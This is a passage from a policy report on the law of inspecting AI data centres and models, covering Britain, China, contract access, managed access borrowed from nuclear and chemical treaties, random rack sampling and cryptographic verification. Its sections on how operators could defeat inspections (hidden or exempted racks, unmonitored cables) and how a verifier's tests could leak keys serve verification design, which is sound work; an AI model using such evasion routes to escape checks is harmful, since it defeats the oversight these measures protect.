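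The ban would be harder to enforce than a food or drug ban. Customs officers can stop a container, but people can use a foreign model over the internet, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. A government may also need the product. The FDA has sometimes exempted medicines from its import bans to avoid shortages, and the government of a country whose hospitals and banks rely on one foreign model would be tempted to make similar exemptions.

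Long notice has also weakened foreign drug inspections. Factories let inspectors in because they could otherwise lose a market, but advance warning gives them time to clean up first. The FDA has often told foreign factories up to twelve weeks ahead, whereas it usually arrives unannounced at American ones. In May 2025, it said it would make more surprise visits abroad.

### Access by contract

An American developer that rents a data hall in Abu Dhabi can include a lease term that lets its auditor enter at any time and count the chips. The auditor works for a private party, so the visit does not normally involve one state exercising power in another. If the landlord refuses entry, the developer can go to arbitration. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But the award may come a year or more after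 the refusal and may provide only money.

A regulator can use contracts to gain access to facilities it could not otherwise enter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical computing services to give the company and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit, wherever the servers are. An AI law could likewise forbid developers to train large models in rented data centres unless the contract gives the regulator access.

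The same EU act goes further for the most important cloud companies, letting European supervisors inspect their premises outside the Union if the company consents and the host country's authority has been officially notified and does not object. The EU's AI Act has no such clause and allows entry to premises only within the Union. Adding one would be fairly easy because the clause respects the host country's sovereignty, but either the company or the host country could block an inspection.

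Some states restrict even private auditors. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code punishes anyone who, without permission, performs a public authority's functions on Swiss soil for a foreign state. An auditor who collects evidence in Zurich because an American regulator ordered it could break this law. A contract with the developer would be no defence.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading developers, but no statute gives it a right to see those models or enter a developer's premises. The arrangement broke down in September 2026. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Washington asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models from the institute, and that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying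 by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he admits that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long such an arrangement will last.

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, as amended in 2020, provide for network security inspections. An inspector can enter the business premises of companies that run essential services at any reasonable time, if there are reasonable grounds to think entry may help the inspection. The inspector can copy documents, question people, carry out tests and order the company to leave evidence undisturbed. The regulations already cover cloud companies, along with sectors such as energy, transport, water and health.

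The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced that November, would extend these powers to data centres in general and treat them as essential services. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing equipment for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so these thresholds correspond to roughly 800 and 8,000 chips. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centres. Operators based abroad would also have duties if they provide the service in Britain.

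Ofcom's inspectors would look for weaknesses that could interrupt or compromise the service. The UK government justifies the change by citing the damage that outages cause, and says that 28% of British businesses rely on data centres. An inspector could test whether an intruder can get into a server hall. But the tenant is mostly responsible for stopping its contractors from copying its model weights, and the inspection would not cover whether the model is dangerous.

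Members of the House of Lords tried to bring AI models within the Bill. They tabled one amendment to probe whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and AI agents, according to the UK Parliament. On 12 October the government promised to consider stronger measures. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. A week later ministers tabled an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI. Secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

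Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and impose sanctions if they do not comply. She argues that a foreign developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He reports that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

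Both are opinion pieces, and both could be partly right, since a power can allow a wide range of actions but apply only after certain incidents. Either way, British officials could not enter an office in San Francisco without American consent, but they could demand information from the company and penalise it in Britain for refusing.

Smith warns that Britain could lose access to the best models if it makes such demands. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures are a reason for caution, but they are weak evidence about the effect of inspections, because Britain had no power to inspect models when developers made those decisions.

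The Bill did not appear to be law by early December 2026. It passed the Commons in June and reached its committee stage in the Lords in September, according to the UK Parliament. MPs debated it again in late November, after the Lords added the clause on AI agents. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming" around 1 December. That week the prime minister again asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but the companies could still decline.

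### China

Chinese officials have more explicit authority over AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 19 lets government departments carry out "supervision and inspection" of a service. The provider must cooperate and give technical support, and must explain on request where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

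Article 19 does not mention entering premises. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore do not cover an unreleased model in a Shanghai laboratory, much as the EU's research exclusion exempts one in Paris.

The police have a clearer right of entry. Rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let officers inspect internet companies, including data centres, on site or remotely. At least two officers must attend an on-site visit, with police identification and a written notice from a police authority at county level or above, but they don't need a judge's warrant. They can enter offices and machine rooms, ask managers for explanations, copy relevant information and check that security measures work. They must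 announce the time and scope of a remote test in advance, and the test must not disrupt the company's network. A company that refuses faces penalties under the Cybersecurity Law.

The police rules cover network security, the records companies keep on their users and measures against illegal content. Officers could use them to inspect a developer's defences against hackers. The rules set no standard for a model's dangerous abilities, and they give authority to the Chinese police, who cannot pass it on to a foreign inspector.

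Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is a further obstacle for foreign verifiers. It bars organisations and people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, so model weights and activity logs count. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

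If an American export officer visited a data centre in Shenzhen and asked to see a week of activity logs, the operator would probably need approval from the Chinese authorities even to show them on a screen. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires that approval before data stored in China is given to a foreign law enforcement body, and the officer works for a body that enforces American law. Letting the officer count chips through a window is less clearly a transfer of data. Article 36 might not cover an inspector from an international organisation, which is not obviously a foreign law enforcement body, but few managers would risk their licence by relying on that argument.

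### What each state would have to change

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is a good model for admitting foreign inspectors to Britain. It lets a minister authorise a named international team to enter a specified area with the rights that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the team. Police officers can help the team, and anyone who obstructs it commits an offence. Parliament could pass a similar act for an AI treaty, covering the offices, data centres and models listed in the treaty. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could not be used to admit foreign inspectors, because it gives powers to British regulators.

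Britain would also have to decide who may receive the results. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to limit information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude Chinese verifiers. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed mainly in response to American antitrust cases, also lets a minister forbid companies to comply with some foreign demands for documents. An AI act would need to override both restrictions for treaty inspections.

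| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter a data centre now | Regulators, if it belongs to a cloud company or another essential service | Police |
| What they check | Security and continuity of the service | Network security, user records, measures against illegal content |
| Power to inspect unreleased models | None | None in the 2023 measures |
| Limits on disclosure abroad | Planned limit to European and Five Eyes partners; ministerial bans under the 1980 act | Official approval under Article 36 |
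| Main change needed | An act authorising named foreign inspectors | Standing approval for disclosure, and a right of entry for foreign inspectors |

China might not have to amend Article 36. Under the article, the authorities must handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, so they could approve in advance every disclosure that an AI treaty requires. If they approved each disclosure separately, an official could delay any inspection. China would also need a domestic rule that obliges companies to admit the verifiers, including to laboratories whose models the 2023 measures do not cover. China has admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, so foreign inspection is not new to its legal system.

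China has already relaxed its secrecy rules under economic pressure. For years it stopped the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors, from checking firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the inspections remained impossible for three years, which put well over 100 companies at risk. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had complete access. China's securities regulator then dropped a rule that Chinese officials had to lead such inspections.

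The United States could try the same approach with chips, allowing sales only if inspectors can visit the data centres that use them. This pressure would weaken as China made more of its own chips. China also gave up less in the audit deal than it would by allowing AI inspections, because the accounting files could be taken to Hong Kong, while inspectors who want to count chips have to enter the data centre.

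## What inspectors may see, copy and share

The law must also specify how much of a data centre inspectors may examine. With unlimited access, a rival government's inspectors might leave with a model's weights, but the visit would be worthless if they saw only what the operator chose to show them. Treaties handle this through managed access, rules that let a site protect sensitive items as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check.

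### The nuclear and chemical rules

Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) lets a state ask for managed access to withhold information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

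During the negotiations, Germany wanted to add classified information to the grounds, and Australia wanted to add national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified. The committee left out both terms. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides which information is commercially sensitive, while the agency decides which inspection activities are necessary. Greece proposed stating the agency's power to decide this in the article, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because governments already understood it that way. An AI treaty should state this power explicitly, because a government defending its most valuable data centre would have good reason to dispute an unwritten understanding.

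The United States restored protection for national security information through its own protocol. The letter that accompanies *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis for the Senate, mentions a separate arrangement listing "particular, but not all, measures" the government intends to use to protect such information. Inspectors therefore cannot know in advance everything the United States might withhold.

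The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, in Part X of its Verification Annex. According to the text published by the OPCW, the inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
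- limit inspectors to a certain number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose (random selective access)

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may also take measures necessary for national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

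Inspectors cannot remove a cover themselves. They must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, and other governments must then decide how to interpret it. No state has demanded a challenge inspection, but the same rules apply to routine inspections at some ordinary chemical plants, so the rules have probably had some use in practice.

Negotiating restrictions takes time, which is a problem if inspectors give only two hours' notice. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the protocol's negotiating record on how a state and the agency would agree on managed access that quickly. In the agency's field trials, states told the agency beforehand which places might need managed access, and in 34 of 35 cases inspectors already at a location reached other parts of the site within 15 minutes. This suggests that operators of AI data centres should also agree on restrictions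 before the first visit.

### Five kinds of secret

An AI treaty could not simply copy the chemical rules, which let operators cover computers and log them off. Inspectors lose little by this at a chemical plant, where most of the evidence is in pipes and tanks, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence, so the operator could hide almost everything. The restriction on what sample analysis may reveal would be more useful. Software could search a cluster's records and report only whether any training run had exceeded the treaty's limit, much as a chemist reports only whether a listed chemical is present.

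A proposed restriction defeats the inspection if it would make a site that is breaking the rule look the same to inspectors as one that is complying. Otherwise, it protects a secret. The same restriction can pass this test for one rule and fail it for another. Hiding a model's weights does no harm when inspectors are counting chips, but it matters a great deal when they want to know whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

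| What the site wants to protect | Harm from exposure | Less intrusive check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model anywhere, and nobody can recall the copy | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the declared one; run tests on the developer's machines | Dangerous abilities that the tests do not cover |
| Training code | Competitors learn methods that took years to develop | Repeat a randomly chosen part of the training on an isolated machine | Training that the developer never declared |
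| Customer data | Private conversations and business secrets become public | Examine totals, such as computing time per customer, without names or content | A forbidden project disguised as an ordinary customer |
| Security controls | Attackers learn where the defences are weak | Try to copy a worthless file that has the same protection as the weights | Weaknesses that this attempt does not use |
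| Military work | An adversary learns what the armed forces can do or whom they are watching | Count chips and measure power use from outside the hall | What the chips are computing |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single number in the weights, the fingerprint changes. Inspectors can therefore confirm, without reading the weights, that the model on a server is the one the developer submitted for testing. But they cannot tell from a new fingerprint whether the developer has fixed a spelling problem or taught the model to write computer viruses. Developers update their models often, and each change that matters would need a new test.

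Having the developer repeat part of the training helps inspectors check its account of how it made a model. The inspectors choose a saved point in the training run, the developer continues training from there for a short time, and the result should closely match the next saved point. The inspectors can confirm the match without reading the code.

During the negotiations on the Additional Protocol, Germany gave the example of plants that do not allow site maps to leave the premises. Inspectors could study a map there but not take it away. An AI inspector could read a developer's security plan under the same condition, then use the decoy file in the table to test whether the plan works. Inspectors should choose the accounts for this test at random, because a developer could otherwise offer them the only contractor's login it had properly secured.

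Military work is the hardest case. If a treaty limits only the number of chips, inspectors can roughly check that number from the power supply without entering the hall. If it limits training, power readings are not enough, because other heavy computing can look similar. Exempting military halls completely would then defeat the inspection, because a government could move a forbidden training run into one. Capping the computing capacity of exempt halls would at least limit the size of that run.

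### Inspecting racks at random

In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Haydn Belfield cites this example in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to support his idea of checking only randomly chosen chips or racks (cabinets of servers) for tampering. He gives no sample size, but calculating one is fairly simple.

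Suppose a data centre has N racks, the operator has altered k of them, and inspectors examine n. The chance that they find at least one altered rack is:

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n racks that inspectors could draw from N. C(N−k, n) is the number of those samples that contain no altered rack. With 1,000 racks, of which 20 are altered, the chances are:

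| Racks inspected | Chance of finding at least one altered rack |
|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5% |
| 100 | 88.1% |
| 138 | 95.0% |

Even twenty racks of 32 H100 chips each, or 640 chips in total, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about nineteen days. This estimate uses the figures behind the draft superintelligence agreement.

The percentages rest on several assumptions:

- Inspectors recognise every altered rack that they examine.
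- The operator has not hidden any racks, so 1,000 is the true total.
- Every rack has the same chance of selection, and none is off limits.
- The operator cannot repair or swap a rack after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

If inspectors recognised only half of the altered racks they examined, they would find at least one in a sample of 100 about 64% of the time, roughly the same as if they examined 50 and recognised every altered rack. The chance would also fall if fewer racks were altered. With only five, inspectors would find at least one in a sample of 100 41% of the time.

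The second and third assumptions matter most. If the operator keeps its 20 altered racks in a secret room, or puts them among 100 racks it declares off limits as military work, inspectors have no chance of finding one, however many racks they examine elsewhere. Random selective access prevents the operator from excluding racks because the inspectors choose which ones to examine, though the operator could still cover the labels on a chosen rack.

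The inspectors should draw the sample themselves after they arrive, from a rack list that the operator can no longer change, and seal the chosen racks immediately. They could also return, and three visits with a fresh sample of 50 racks each time would give them a 95.5% chance of finding an altered rack, provided the operator left all 20 altered throughout.

### Testing a model without seeing it

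Rack inspections can show that monitoring equipment is intact, but something still has to check what the chips compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, propose a way to do this without showing the verifier the model. It works in four steps:

1. Hardware in the operator's data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" to the data in use, including the code and the weights. Like a fingerprint, this short string fixes the data without revealing it.
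2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which the parties to the agreement have built together and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the data match the commitment, so the operator cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. The computers run the verifier's secret tests on the data, and only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. The alternative is new hardware that does only one job, such as recording commitments to everything that passes through a network cable. A simple device is easier to trust because rival governments could make it together in an older chip factory, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

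Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chips might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, though the whole system would take longer. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. They say the cost and difficulty of using the network devices on a large scale remain unclear.

The design would greatly reduce what inspectors need to see, but it has two weak points. The neutral data centre would be a very attractive target for spies because it would hold the best models of several countries in one building. The secret tests could also leak information. A dishonest verifier could write a test that returns "yes" if a particular bit of an encryption key is 1, then repeat it for the next bit. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits. That is far too little to copy a model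 with trillions of bits of weights, but enough to reveal three 256-bit keys. The parties would need to limit the number of answers and inspect one another's tests, but a test is no longer secret once the operator has read it. A few officials from each side could instead review the tests inside the neutral data centre and leave without notes.

The hardware would not create any legal duties. A treaty and its implementing legislation would still have to:

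- require operators to install the devices and send all relevant traffic through them
- let inspectors enter data centres to look for cables that bypass the devices
- require operators to keep the committed data for a fixed period and send it for testing on request
- protect the neutral data centre from searches and court orders in the country where it stands
- exempt these transfers from export controls and from laws such as Article 36 of China's Data Security Law
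- specify what happens if the data do not match the commitment, or never arrive

Inspectors still need the right to enter, because a commitment covers only the data that the device receives. An operator with one unmonitored cable could run a forbidden project alongside an approved one, and every test in the neutral data centre would still pass.

### Vetting inspectors and preventing espionage

The fear of spying has some basis, since American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq for eavesdropping. Letting states reject individual inspectors is one protection. Under the Additional Protocol, a state has three months to object after the IAEA tells it that the Board has approved an inspector. It can also ask the agency to withdraw an inspector later.

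A state can abuse its right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. The problem could be worse for AI, because qualified inspectors would be harder to replace. An AI treaty could let each state reject a fixed share of proposed inspectors, perhaps a quarter, without giving reasons, and require the state to justify any further objections.

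The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. But the accusing state can send an observer. The observer may talk to that state's embassy throughout the visit, and the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The accused state controls which parts of the site the observer sees. It can also refuse the observer altogether, although the final report must then record the refusal. At an AI data centre, the observer might be an engineer from a rival laboratory, so a state would often have a good reason to refuse.

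A site may suspect that inspectors' instruments contain listening devices, while inspectors may suspect that the site's instruments would give false readings. The inspectors could bring several identical instruments and let the site choose one to take apart. This would not prove the others safe, but inspectors who hid a device would risk discovery at every inspection.

The Additional Protocol also requires states to allow free communication between inspectors and their headquarters, including by satellite and from unattended cameras. For AI, the treaty could limit the speed of the connection. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about three months to send, while a written report would take seconds.

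### Keeping, sharing and leaking information

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* notes that the annexes are as binding as the articles. Inspectors may request only the information they need and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there. OPCW staff see confidential information only if their work requires it.

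AI inspectors could follow most of these rules. For example, they could leave activity logs in a sealed cabinet at the data centre and take away only a signed statement of what they checked. If a dispute arose, both sides could open the cabinet together. Destroying the logs immediately would protect the operator better, but then nobody could recheck a mistaken finding.

After a challenge inspection, inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their main office. It goes promptly to the accuser, the accused state and the 41-member Executive Council. The accused state has a right to point out confidential information in the draft final report, but it may not receive that draft until 20 days after the inspection. By then, dozens of governments may have read the same information in the preliminary report. Inspectors are supposed to leave out irrelevant facts from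 the start, but they may not recognise an AI trade secret. An AI treaty could give the site one day to mark secrets in the preliminary report, without letting it change the findings.

OPCW staff must keep secrets even after they leave, and they sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment. The annex does not stop them from working for a competitor of a company they inspected, and the European Commission's rules for its AI experts have the same gap. A former inspector could keep every document confidential and still steer a new employer away from a method that had failed elsewhere, which would be nearly impossible to prove. Paying departing inspectors not to work for a developer for a year would be expensive, but a small inspectorate could probably afford it.

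The negotiators of the Additional Protocol also discussed what should happen after a leak. Spain wanted the text to define the IAEA's responsibility, Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission. The final text requires procedures for breaches but leaves the details to the agency and its Board. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty of confidentiality. This is encouraging, though states might not publicise leaks they discovered.

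Under the chemical weapons treaty, the head of the OPCW can discipline staff who leak information and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW. But the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for leaks by its staff. An American company can seek compensation from its own government under the 1998 statute, but companies in other countries may have no such remedy.

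Making an AI inspectorate liable would not help much unless it could pay. The OPCW's annual budget is only about €80 million, while a leading model's weights may be worth billions. Member states would have to guarantee the payments, and would probably agree only if inspectors never took away copies of the weights.
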